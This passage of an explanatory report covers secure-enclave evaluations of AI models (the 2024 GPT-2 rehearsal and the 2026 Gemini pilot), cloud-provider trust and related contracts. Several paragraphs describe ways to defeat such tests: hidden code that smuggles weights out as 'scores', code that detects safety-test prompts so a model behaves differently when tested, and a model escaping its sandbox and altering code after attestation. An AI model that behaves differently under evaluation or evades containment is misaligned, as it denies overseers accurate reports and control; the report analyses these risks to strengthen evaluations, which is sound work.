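Designers of joint systems need real payments to show that pooling works, but regulators want to see that it works before they allow the use of real payments. The Dutch bill would have allowed the monitoring first and required ministers to evaluate it within five years. A more cautious approach would be to permit a single test on old payments from cases in which courts have since convicted the launderers. Investigators could then count how many of the convicted people a joint system would have flagged before any one bank did, and how many innocent customers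 it would also have flagged.

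## Enclave evaluations of AI models in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first enclave evaluation of an AI model with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anyone could download the model and test questions, so the evaluation put no real secrets at risk, much like the banks' trials, most of which used invented customers. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had tested one of its models in the same way, but with a secret model and secret questions. Both projects used PySyft, OpenMined's software for proposing, approving and running a computation on assets that belong to different organisations.

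### The rehearsal in 2024

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's unreleased models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. Each organisation kept its asset on its own server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined a protected AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support confidential computing.

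Because the researcher had to write a test for a model she couldn't examine, each organisation also supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format as the real one but invented contents, much like OpenSAFELY's dummy data. She wrote her test in Python, using the mock versions as a guide, and submitted it with rules on what it could take in, how it could run and who would get the results. Staff on both sides then reviewed all the code and signed it. After they had signed, PySyft moved the model and the questions into the enclave, ran the test and sent the results to the researcher, and the enclave shut down.

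The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time working out and approving what to run.

That is probably close to the best case, because everyone was on the same call and a mistake would have exposed only public files. Trask and colleagues also listed the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part as one measure of the burden. They published no figure for it, but it could easily be weeks.

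*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who had worked on OpenMined's software, describes similar problems. Between 2021 and 2023 the designer interviewed people at AI companies, campaign groups and universities. Joint projects struggled even when the enclave worked, because people found its guarantees hard to interpret and weren't sure how it would enforce the rules. One of the designer's prototypes let everyone whose data was at stake discuss a proposed computation and vote on it, and gave each side a veto. People on the 2024 call asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

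The researcher could see GPT-2's entire design, a large problem that the trial left unsolved. This did no harm because GPT-2 was already public, but a developer with a secret design would be unlikely to agree to it.

### A real model and unused questions

The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions.

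Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies. *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that would run some first-of-a-kind audits but did not aim to become the regular auditor. AVERI took no payment for the pilot, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It does not accept money from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

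AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, the consortium behind MedPerf. MLCommons keeps some of the benchmark's prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed the ones AVERI used. They were meant to elicit hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, or help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that had defined the hazards.

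### From agreement to result

Trask and colleagues describe a general seven-step procedure in their technical report on the pilot. With Google as the model's owner and AVERI as the evaluator, the steps would be as follows:

1. Google and AVERI agree to run a test. Google prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and AVERI prepares its questions and any code of its own.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it.
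3. Each asks the enclave for a signed report on its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its asset for the other to practise on. For an ordinary chatbot test they can skip this and name a standard interface.
5. Each uploads its secret asset and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each reads what it can of the other's code, checks the enclave's confirmation that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, and approves the code.
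7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever of them they chose when submitting it.

In this order, the secret assets enter the enclave before anyone has approved the code, whereas in 2024 they entered after approval. This should be safe if PySyft has no serious flaws, because PySyft is supposed to run nothing without both approvals. Approving the code first would be safer, because a flaw could then expose only what was already in the enclave. According to MINT Research, the pilot itself followed that safer order.

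The pilot's enclave ran on Google's cloud and combined an Intel processor with a single H100. Google's software streamed the model's weights into the enclave. The model then communicated with the test program through a channel between programs on the same machine, so the questions did not have to cross a network.

### Code that the other side may not read

In 2024 both sides had shown each other all their code, but Google could not do this with AVERI because the code that runs Gemini contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose a way around this problem. Even the most secret program consists of smaller operations, and the smallest of them are not secret. A language model's code mostly adds and multiplies tables of numbers, using public toolkits such as PyTorch and JAX. The trade secrets are which operations the developer chose and how it arranged them.

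Google could therefore show AVERI the parts of the program that receive questions and return answers, and black out the parts in between. A tool called syft-restrict would check whether the hidden parts used only operations on an allowlist. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection or saving data where another program might send it out. AVERI would not know what the hidden code did with its questions, but it would know that the code could not send them to Google.

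DataSHIELD also restricts researchers to approved functions, but its functions check every summary before returning it. Syft-restrict would let hidden code perform any calculation, as long as the code could not send anything out.

An evaluator could use the same method to hide its scoring code from the developer. This is riskier, because the evaluator usually receives the result. If AVERI's hidden code copied some of the model's weights into a table labelled "scores", the enclave itself would deliver them to AVERI, and the code would not need a network connection. Trask and colleagues say that the operations on an evaluator's list must not leak the developer's secrets, but copying a number can be harmless or disastrous depending on the number. Google would also have to limit the form and size of the result.

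An allowlist also doesn't prove that hidden code will behave the same way outside a test. A developer could write code that uses only arithmetic to detect questions that look like a safety test and make the model refuse them, much as Volkswagen programmed its engines to run cleaner during emissions tests.

In the pilot, Google and AVERI did not manage to apply the allowlist to all of the code. Gemini uses Google's own versions of some operations, and the partners judged that replacing them all with public ones would take too much engineering. Some of the code was therefore neither open to inspection nor covered by the allowlist, and AVERI knowingly accepted this.

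AVERI's questions passed through code that only Google could read, on a machine in Google's cloud, and Google's services also verified the attestation. The enclave's operating system may have prevented the questions from leaving, since enclave software normally restricts outgoing messages. That would be a useful second safeguard, but Trask and colleagues describe no attempt to break through it.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced for DeepMind that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true of Google's staff doing their normal work, but Google might have been able to obtain the prompts deliberately, through a hidden instruction in the unchecked code. AVERI's decision still seems sensible, since the usual alternative was to send Google the prompts in plain text and rely on its promise not to keep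 them.

### Who read the answers

Trask and colleagues give two accounts of what left the enclave. Their diagram shows "aggregate metrics" going to the evaluator, which would mean something like the percentage of questions that drew a harmful answer. According to their text, AVERI encrypted and decrypted both the prompts and the model's answers, and its staff judged the answers, so they must have received individual answers and not only totals. Probably the diagram shows the general framework and the text describes the pilot.

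Releasing every answer reveals none of AVERI's confidential information, because AVERI already has the questions. Google reveals a little more, though any paying customer can also question Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and read its replies. If the model were unreleased, an outsider would learn something new about its abilities from every answer.

Full answers also give an evaluator more room to smuggle out weights. A thousand answers of 500 words each take up about 3 megabytes, while a percentage takes up a few bytes. Even so, an evaluator who filled all the answers with stolen weights would need 10,000 such runs to copy a 30-gigabyte model. A developer that limited the number of runs and the length of the answers would face little risk of such theft.

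Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based computing, describes a similar arrangement, a "verifiable clean room" for AI audits. The auditor receives only the results of a computation that both sides agreed on. The level of protection depends on what they agree to release, which could be one percentage or every answer in full.

Human grading has advantages. MLCommons normally relies on automatic grading for AILuminate and warns that this adds noise where the criteria are subjective. A person may also notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon and then explains it in a footnote. But people can read only a limited number of answers, and two graders may apply the same standard differently.

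Google DeepMind also could not check the grading. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. If AVERI had called a harmless answer dangerous, DeepMind could not have cited the answer to dispute the grade. The two could have asked a third party to regrade a sample, but that party would then have seen some of the questions.

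After grading, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with its observations and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. AVERI had to decide how much to reveal, as a clean team does when it describes a rival's costs to its own company's directors. If AVERI told Google that the model gave bad advice about self-harm when the user claimed to be a nurse, Google could fix the problem but would also learn what one of the questions was about. Reporting only "some weaknesses on self-harm" would keep the question secret but be much less useful. Repeated reports on the same questions would gradually reveal more of them.

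### What the partners risked

Neither AVERI nor Google published a score, so outsiders learned nothing about the model's safety. They did learn that a large AI company and an outside evaluator were both willing to entrust real assets to such a system. OpenMined says the 2024 trial had not achieved this, and credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with taking unfamiliar technology seriously. Their approval is useful evidence because such staff would normally stop a company from putting its weights into somebody else's software.

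However, a leak would have been embarrassing, not catastrophic. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been generally available for 13 months, and Google had designed it for speed and low cost. MLCommons keeps its reserve prompts to replace old ones, and it could have replaced the reserve prompts too. A developer might hesitate much longer before risking its strongest unreleased model, and so might an intelligence agency before risking its questions about weapons.

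Everyone involved also wanted the pilot to succeed, and nobody has reported trying to break it. A proper security test would need attackers on both sides. A team at Google could try to extract the prompts through the unchecked code, and a team at AVERI could try to extract some of the weights. The organisers of the British and American prize competition hired attackers for this reason. The public accounts of the pilot come mainly from its participants, and half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. The participants are open about the shortcomings they found, but they are not the people most likely to look for others.

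It is also unclear whether AVERI tested the model that customers use, because none of the seven steps connects the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service. AVERI could check by sending several hundred ordinary questions to both the enclave model and the public service and comparing the answers. Models often answer the same question differently each time, so a few mismatches would mean little, but a consistent difference would be suspicious. Trask and colleagues report no such comparison.

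### Secret questions can still be poor ones

Keeping questions secret prevents a model from scoring misleadingly high because it has already seen them, but it doesn't make them good questions. MLCommons says that a good result on AILuminate means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts may differ from what a real malicious user would type. The results also depend on which prompts the testers happen to choose.

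A small test makes this last problem worse. If a model gave no harmful answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, it would give about 30,000 harmful answers to a million such prompts.

The pilot also covered only the simplest kind of test, in which the evaluator sends a prompt and reads the reply. Some evaluators want to record a model's internal activity while it answers, or to change that activity and see what happens. Trask and colleagues mention such work as a reason evaluators ask for weights. An enclave could run these tests too, but the evaluator's code would have to access the model's internals directly, so the developer would need to examine that code much more carefully.

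### Larger models and more capable ones

The whole model fitted on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 of these chips for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the system to clusters of chips with encrypted connections between them. One difficulty, according to the account of the 2024 trial, is that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model even if nobody could read the messages.

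Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves might help with tests of highly capable models, for example on hacking. They write that if a model altered its own weights or the sandbox meant to contain it, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. This seems too optimistic, because the chip takes its fingerprints as the software loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in later might change the code after the enclave had issued its signed report, and a model that escaped its sandbox might be able to do the same. To catch it, the enclave would have to keep checking its software throughout the test, using a checker that the model could not reach.

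Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing power as the main bottleneck. They do not say how long either took. Some of this work should be quicker in later evaluations, since Google and AVERI could reuse a contract and review only the changes to the code. A new evaluator would still have to decide for itself whether to trust the set-up.

### Government evaluators

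The Singapore test resembled a test between states more than AVERI's did, because a national institute used its own secret questions on a foreign company's model. Singapore AISI is the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that works with the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The institute used prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

A general benchmark could easily miss such content. A remark about one ethnic group may be inflammatory in one country and mean nothing to a grader in another. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* acknowledges a related problem, that the automatic graders required for AILuminate do not cover many African languages and contexts well enough. A national institute can supply both the questions and people who understand the answers.

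The partners have published much less about this test than about AVERI's. Trask and colleagues name the model and the subject of the prompts, but do not say who judged the answers or in what form the answers left the enclave. OpenMined refers readers to accounts by DeepMind, AVERI and MLCommons, but not to any by the Singapore institute.

A few months earlier, on 27 March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential for reasons such as trade secrets, data protection or national security.

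The findings are meant to inform voluntary standards. NIST gives a modest example of a use, measuring how much AI improves workers' productivity. The announcement lists no model to be tested and no AI company that has agreed to take part, so it is evidence of official interest in the method, not of another evaluation.

MINT Research reports that, from 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Carly Tryens, who wrote AVERI's account of the pilot, argues that such rules require security and privacy but include little detail on how to achieve them. She wants lawmakers to be ambitious in requiring deep access, since she sees enclaves as a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing. The pilot supports her view for tests that need only a model's answers,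 but it did not try deeper access.

NIST also has a simpler programme for protecting test questions, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, whose first three tasks concern image analysis. Developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment that NIST provides. They can't train on the questions and don't have to approve anybody's secret code, but they have to be willing to let an American government agency run the test.

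## What the cloud provider must be trusted with

When AVERI tested Gemini, it sent its secret prompts to a machine in Google's cloud and relied on the enclave to keep Google from seeing them. Cloud companies make sweeping claims about this protection. Google says of its enclave for matching customer lists that "no one — including Google — can access the data being processed". Microsoft says it can't access unencrypted data on Azure if the customer has enabled confidential computing and set it up properly.

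The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is less confident. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), it recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence but considers them too weak to stop an administrator who actively attacks a particular customer. It advises anyone who fears their cloud provider to choose another or use their own machines.

### What the promise depends on

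A provider might break the promise because it is dishonest or because a government orders it to. This table lists what a customer relies on, what such a provider could do and whether the customer would notice.

| The customer relies on | What the provider could do | Would the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | With the maker's help or a stolen chip key, pass off an ordinary server as an enclave | No, the signature would be valid |
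| Firmware, which starts the machine | Start the machine with altered code | Only if the attestation report covers that code and the customer can inspect it |
| Physical custody | Extract secrets from the machine | Probably not |
| The operating-system image | Publish an image with a hidden flaw | Perhaps, if outsiders can rebuild it or take it apart |
| The attestation service | Vouch for a machine that is not an enclave | Not from the service's answer alone |
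| Key release | Give the key to a different program | Perhaps, from a log that the provider keeps |
| Identity accounts | Act as the customer and change who gets the key | Perhaps, from the same log |
| Billing | Learn or disclose who rented what, and for how long | No |
| Availability | Stop the test | Yes, but not whether it was deliberate |

The chip maker's firmware is closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Trask and colleagues consider this a limited risk, because every customer gets the same firmware and can refuse a machine that runs an outdated version. The cloud provider often supplies the firmware that starts each virtual machine, and ANSSI found that customers often can't inspect it. They also can't inspect the code of the simulated security chip that records what loads afterwards. Microsoft places everything that Azure manages outside the trusted computing base. ANSSI names no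 companies, but its findings suggest that some of the provider's code is often inside that base.

An enclave should receive the key to the data only after attestation. A key service usually releases the key to approved programs, and an account system controls who can change the approvals. A provider that runs both could approve a program of its own. ANSSI concludes that customers who rely on such services have to trust the provider's whole environment. Supplying their own key doesn't help, because they must still trust the provider to use it as promised.

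Billing records can also reveal secrets. AWS warns customers not to put sensitive information in names or tags, because these may end up in billing or diagnostic logs. In an AI test, the bill would show how many chips the test used and for how long, which would hint at the size of a secret model.

The risk that someone turns the machine off matters in a test whose result one side may dislike. Security analysts tend to set this risk aside because no enclave can prevent it. ANSSI leaves it out of its analysis, and the security company Trail of Bits does the same for Amazon's enclaves in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024). Whoever operates the machine could also interfere less obviously, for example by giving the enclave too little memory. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* warns that such limits might trigger errors that developers have hardly tested.

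### Clean rooms without an enclave

In an ordinary clean room, the provider's software has to read the data, so a customer depends on the provider's internal controls to prevent the provider's staff from accessing it. To run a proprietary model on a customer's encrypted data, AWS Clean Rooms needs permission to decrypt it. AWS uses its own keys unless the customer supplies one.

A customer that supplies a key can withdraw the permission at any time. For some tables, it can also see every use of the key in a log. But AWS keeps the log, and withdrawing permission does not destroy copies that somebody has already made. The clean rooms that Databricks offers on Azure likewise use a central environment that Databricks manages, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure Databricks Clean Rooms?*

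AWS explains that columns companies encrypt with a shared key stay hidden from it too, because the companies agree on the key outside the service. But an ordinary AI model can't process encrypted records.

### Enclaves on three clouds

Azure's enclave-based clean room is still in limited preview, and *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* tells customers not to use it for personal data. Russinovich (2026), Azure's chief technology officer, says in a presentation that each company uploads its key with a policy on when the service may release it. Every company whose data a query uses must approve it. Microsoft publishes the source code of its programs in the clean room, and customers can check that the programs came from this code, but the proof comes from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

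MedPerf and the Gemini pilot used Google's Confidential Space. Google Cloud's security overview of Confidential Space considers three attackers: the person who runs the program, someone who sends false messages to the attestation service, and a data owner who supplies harmful data. It does not include Google among them, and it excludes attacks on Google Cloud and attacks that corrupt the firmware or operating system before the customer uses them.

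Some of the defences also depend on Google's honesty. If an attacker altered the firmware in a virtual machine's memory, Google's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, would load a clean copy at the next restart. This protects against an outsider, but not against someone who controls the hypervisor.

Google's advertising customers get even less proof by default. They see a badge indicating that Google is using an enclave, but Google provides attestation only to those who encrypt their data first. Anyone who wants to read the code has to ask to join a review programme. Most advertisers therefore rely on Google's own statement that it can't see their data.

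Outside reviews of Confidential Space help, but they have limits too. The security company NCC Group reviewed it in 2022 but excluded physical access to the processor and side channels, which are indirect leaks through, for example, timing. Google commissioned NCC Group to test a newer version, which it did mainly by probing the running system (NCC Group, 2025).

AWS, by contrast, relies on having built its servers without any way for its staff to log in or read a customer's memory. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, its Nitro enclaves have the same protection from AWS as any server that a customer rents on the Nitro system. Their additional purpose is to keep out the customer's own staff. NCC Group reviewed the server design in 2023 and supported AWS's claims, according to AWS (2026).

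Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports a more recent step on AWS's newest servers, a mathematical proof that the software separating customers from each other and from AWS staff works as specified. The proof covers starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proof. The proof is strong evidence against accidental flaws, but AWS could still replace the software with a version that lacks the protection.

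### What Google controlled in the Gemini pilot

Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and supplied the firmware and operating system. Its services also signed and verified the attestation report. The chips and PySyft came from other organisations.

In their general description of enclaves, Trask and colleagues write that each participant checks the attestation report for itself and need not trust a central service. They acknowledge that the pilot required more trust in Google than this. The 2024 rehearsal divided the roles better. Trask and colleagues report that Microsoft and Nvidia ran the attestation services, and neither company owned the model or evaluated it.

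AVERI also could not rebuild the pilot's operating system to check it. The source code is open, Google publishes the fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce an identical copy. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the image Google had published, but not that Google had built that image from the public code.

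### Would cheating take two companies?

Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude, because their roles are divided. The cloud provider runs the machine but can't read the chip's secrets, and the chip maker, which could misuse its keys, doesn't run the machine. This is persuasive in ordinary business, because a chip maker that helped one cloud company spy could lose the trust of all its other customers.

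The argument is strongest when the customer checks the chip's report directly against the chip maker's certificates. It is weaker for the pilot, because AVERI relied on Google's services for the check. If Google had wanted the prompts, it might have used its own service, without Intel's help, to certify an ordinary server as secure. AVERI would have received a valid signature and sent its prompts to a server where Google could read them. Nvidia's separate check of the graphics chip might have made this harder, and there is no sign that Google tried it.

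Amazon runs AWS and also designs the cards in its Nitro system, through a subsidiary. Other providers are also designing more of their own hardware. *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes Google Cloud's own motherboards and security chip, and Microsoft puts its own security chip in Azure servers. These parts may well keep thieves out better. But the collusion argument depends on an independent company controlling the crucial secrets, so it would fail if a provider also designed the chip that protects the enclave.

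### What physical access changes

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current enclaves. The attacks affect products from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. A cloud provider has physical access to every machine it owns and would not need the chip maker's help to carry out such an attack.

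Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. AMD (2025) said that it planned no fix because its enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel also kept to its position that such attacks are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). Both manufacturers had set this limit before the research appeared. But ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present enclaves as safe as a customer's own computers, a claim that would have to cover physical attacks.

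How much this matters depends on whom the customer fears. A dishonest technician would have to get past the data centre's guards, cameras and access records, but if the company's management ordered the attack, the guards would let the technician in.

### Orders from a government

A provider that can decrypt its customers' data can be forced to hand that data over, and a US court can forbid it from telling the customer. Storing the data in another country may not help, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored.

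An enclave makes such an order harder to carry out, because the provider has no readable copy. The government would have to make the provider help break the protection, for example by vouching for a false enclave or letting government technicians work on the machine. It is unclear whether US courts would compel this much help. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court settled the question.

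ANSSI notes that enclaves are not designed to resist an attacker with great power to coerce suppliers. It also says that enclaves alone do not meet the requirements for protection from non-European law in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, its security standard for cloud services.

Government pressure also weakens the collusion argument. Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all American, so the US government could press both the chip maker and the provider. Neither company would need a commercial reason to cheat, or even need to know what the other had done.

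### Reducing the trust required

The easiest improvement is to let someone other than the provider verify the attestation report. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that Google made Intel's verification service generally available for Confidential Space in June 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview*, the service works only on machines with Intel's enclave technology. The Gemini pilot used such a machine, so a similar test could probably take Google out of the verification step. The evaluator would not have to trust another company, because it already has to trust Intel's chip. But Intel's service would show only which operating system was running, not whether that system was trustworthy.

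A reproducible operating-system image would help with that. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. Google already has a smaller reproducible program, Oak Functions, which runs secret code and prevents it from storing data or opening network connections. But new versions come out regularly, and Gonzalez and Kolga (2025), in *Don't Trust, Verify*, say that rebuilding each one can become impractical. They instead accept any version from a source to which only the Oak team can publish, so users must again trust the publisher. An evaluator that runs a few tests a year could avoid this by rebuilding one version and accepting only that version.

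Open firmware would let outsiders check the code that runs before the operating system. Google and AMD reviewed the source code of AMD's enclave technology together, found problems of varying severity, and AMD fixed those that applied, according to Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*. Apple got more openness when it extended its private AI service to Google's cloud. Lugani and Narjala report that the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines. Few evaluators have Apple's bargaining power, but they could ask for the same software.

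Splitting a key among several parties prevents the provider's key service from releasing it alone. In the version that Google Cloud describes, each party holds a share that is useless by itself, and only an approved program in an enclave can combine the shares. AVERI could keep one share on its own computer and release it after checking the enclave. This would protect the prompts from a corrupt key service or a stolen account at the provider, but not from someone who could read the enclave, because the complete key would be inside. Splitting the key also adds a way for the test to fail, since ANSSI warns that an outage at either the provider or a separate key holder would stop the whole system.

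Using chips from several makers helps less than it seems to. In the Gemini pilot, the Intel processor and the Nvidia graphics chip both handled secrets in readable form. Having two chips in one machine makes it harder to fake the whole system, but a flaw in either can be enough to leak the prompts. To avoid depending on one maker, the parties would have to split each secret between machines with different chips. Neither machine would then hold anything readable, but computing on the split secrets would require the slow cryptographic methods that enclaves were meant to avoid. It would be faster to run the same test in full on both machines and compare the results. This could expose a false score, but the secrets could then leak from either machine.

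None of these measures fully protects a machine from the people who physically control it, so the parties could put it in a building they guard together. *The Trusted Server* (von Bomhard, Ahlborn and colleagues, 2018) describes a server for medical research that needs no enclave and could suit such a building. Everyone involved can inspect copies of its disks beforehand. When the server starts work, it deletes its user accounts and erases the stored key to its disks, keeping a copy only in working memory. Nobody can log in after that, and a power cut makes the data permanently unreadable.

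Von Bomhard and colleagues claim that an attacker could then get the data only by guessing the key. That claim is too strong for an unguarded server, because the key is in memory while the server runs. The server also publishes its own logs as proof that nobody has altered it, but an altered server could publish false logs. If guards from both sides watched the server from the inspection until the end of the test, neither side could tamper with it alone.

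The parties would still have to trust the hardware they had bought, and pay for the building and the guards. A single locked room might be enough for a model the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fitted on one graphics chip. A model that needed a large cluster would require something closer to a jointly guarded data centre.

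## Contracts, penalties and liability behind the technology

Enclaves and query rules control who can read what, but they don't settle disputes over permission, disclosure or payment. Suppose a company tests its sepsis model on a hospital's records in a jointly guarded room, and the enclave works perfectly and releases only a score. The hospital may not have had permission to use the records this way. The company may want to keep a bad score secret, while the hospital wants to warn other hospitals. If the score is bad because a clerk mislabelled 200 patients, the two sides may disagree about who pays for a second test. They need contracts to settle these questions, and the law imposes further duties and penalties.

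A company can mislead people even with results it obtained lawfully. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI developer tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and published the best score. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. An enclave would run all 27 tests correctly but would not stop the developer from publishing only the best score. A contract could require the developer to publish every score or none, and a log like EscrowAI's would show how many tests were run.

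### The documents behind a hospital test

One contract may do several of these jobs, but lawyers usually distinguish five documents.

| Document | Who agrees to it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Data use agreement | The hospital and the company | What the company may do with the data |
| Business associate agreement | The hospital and any firm that handles patient records for it | Privacy duties under US law |
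| Licence | The model's owner and whoever runs the model | What others may do with the model |
| Service terms | The cloud provider and each customer | Permitted uses and the provider's liability |
| Confidentiality agreement | The hospital and the company | Who may learn about the model, the data and the score |

US health-privacy rules require a data use agreement when, for example, a hospital gives researchers records that omit names but include dates and postcodes. The researchers must promise not to identify or contact the patients. That promise matters less if an enclave hides the records from the company testing its algorithm, but the hospital still needs a lawful reason to use them. CHAI bars users of EscrowAI from using patient data unlawfully or without consent, but an attestation report can't show whether they have complied.

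A hospital also needs a business associate agreement with any outside firm that handles patient records on its behalf, such as a cloud company. The US health department, HHS, published sample wording in 2013. Under it, the firm promises not to use or disclose records "other than as permitted or required by the Agreement" or by law, and must hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. The firm must also report any misuse "of which it becomes aware", so misuse may go unreported if the firm doesn't look for it.

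The firm also agrees to open its "internal practices, books, and records" to HHS. A hospital that wants to inspect them must negotiate that right separately. The hospital can end the agreement if it decides that the firm "has violated a material term", and the firm must then return or destroy the patient records if feasible.

### What a cloud company promises

AWS accepts very little financial risk under its standard customer agreement, which it updated in June 2026. It provides its services "as is", excludes liability for "the value of your content", and caps other damages at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If an AI developer paid $5,000 to rent an enclave and a mistake by AWS let someone steal weights that cost $100 million to train, the developer could recover at most $5,000, unless the law overrode the cap. A large customer might negotiate better terms,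 but a cloud company is unlikely to accept liability for the full value of a leading AI model in return for a small rental fee.

AWS's service terms also state that its staff can't read customers' content on Nitro servers. A customer who proved this false might have a claim for breach of contract, which would be harder to bring if the statement appeared only on a marketing page. But the liability cap would presumably still apply, and the customer would first have to find out that the statement was false.

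Compensation for an interrupted test is small too. AWS aims to keep its clean rooms available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and gives customers a credit if it misses the target. AWS can also end a customer's agreement on 30 days' notice for any reason, or immediately to comply with a government's request.

The clean-room terms bar customers from using the service to "identify a person or associate such information with an identifiable person". The newspaper that worked out what Jane Smith bought would break these terms, even though the software allowed both of its queries. However, the grocer could give it permission, and Jane Smith would have no say. The newspaper also made its promise to AWS, not to the grocer. AWS leaves dealings between the two companies to their own separate terms, "if any", so a grocer without such a contract might struggle to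 sue.

The companies also need to agree on deletion. Under an earlier version of the terms, AWS would delete both companies' content from the shared dataset at either company's request. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that AWS reworded this clause in July 2026. Withdrawing content now ends access to it or removes it from intermediate tables, which hold results for use in later queries. ConductAtlas considers that the change clarifies the clause and leaves customers' rights much the same. Neither version appears to cover a list that the newspaper has already downloaded.

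Law360's *How Cos. Can Use Data Clean Rooms to Address Privacy* (2025) advises companies to agree in advance on who owns the results, because they may otherwise face disputes over trade secrets and copyright. For example, a list of the grocer's customers likely to change brands might draw on both companies' records. Each company could reasonably claim the list and might object if the other sold it to a rival supermarket.

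### Duties that survive encryption

According to HHS, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records is a business associate under HIPAA even if it has no key to them. Encryption does not stop malware from corrupting the records or keep them available in an emergency, and the company could still misuse them by locking the hospital out. Health Data Management's *New guidance lays out HIPAA obligations for cloud computing* points out that the company has to obey HIPAA's rules even if nobody has signed an agreement.

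Encryption relaxes the duty to report breaches. If thieves copy records that the company encrypted to the official standard, the company need not report a breach to the hospital unless the thieves also got the key. This makes sense as long as the key stays safe, but thieves could keep the files and look for the key later. The hospital may still hear about the theft, because HHS's sample agreement also requires reports of lesser security incidents and a hospital can demand stricter notice.

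In the European Union, the duties depend more on who can identify the people in the data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB pseudonymised some of the comments, disguising who wrote them, and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the people who had commented complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them, but a lower court annulled that decision.

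On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned the lower court's judgment in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If Deloitte could not work out who had written a comment, the comment might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. But the SRB knew who had written the comments when it collected them, so it had to tell those people then who might receive the comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them.

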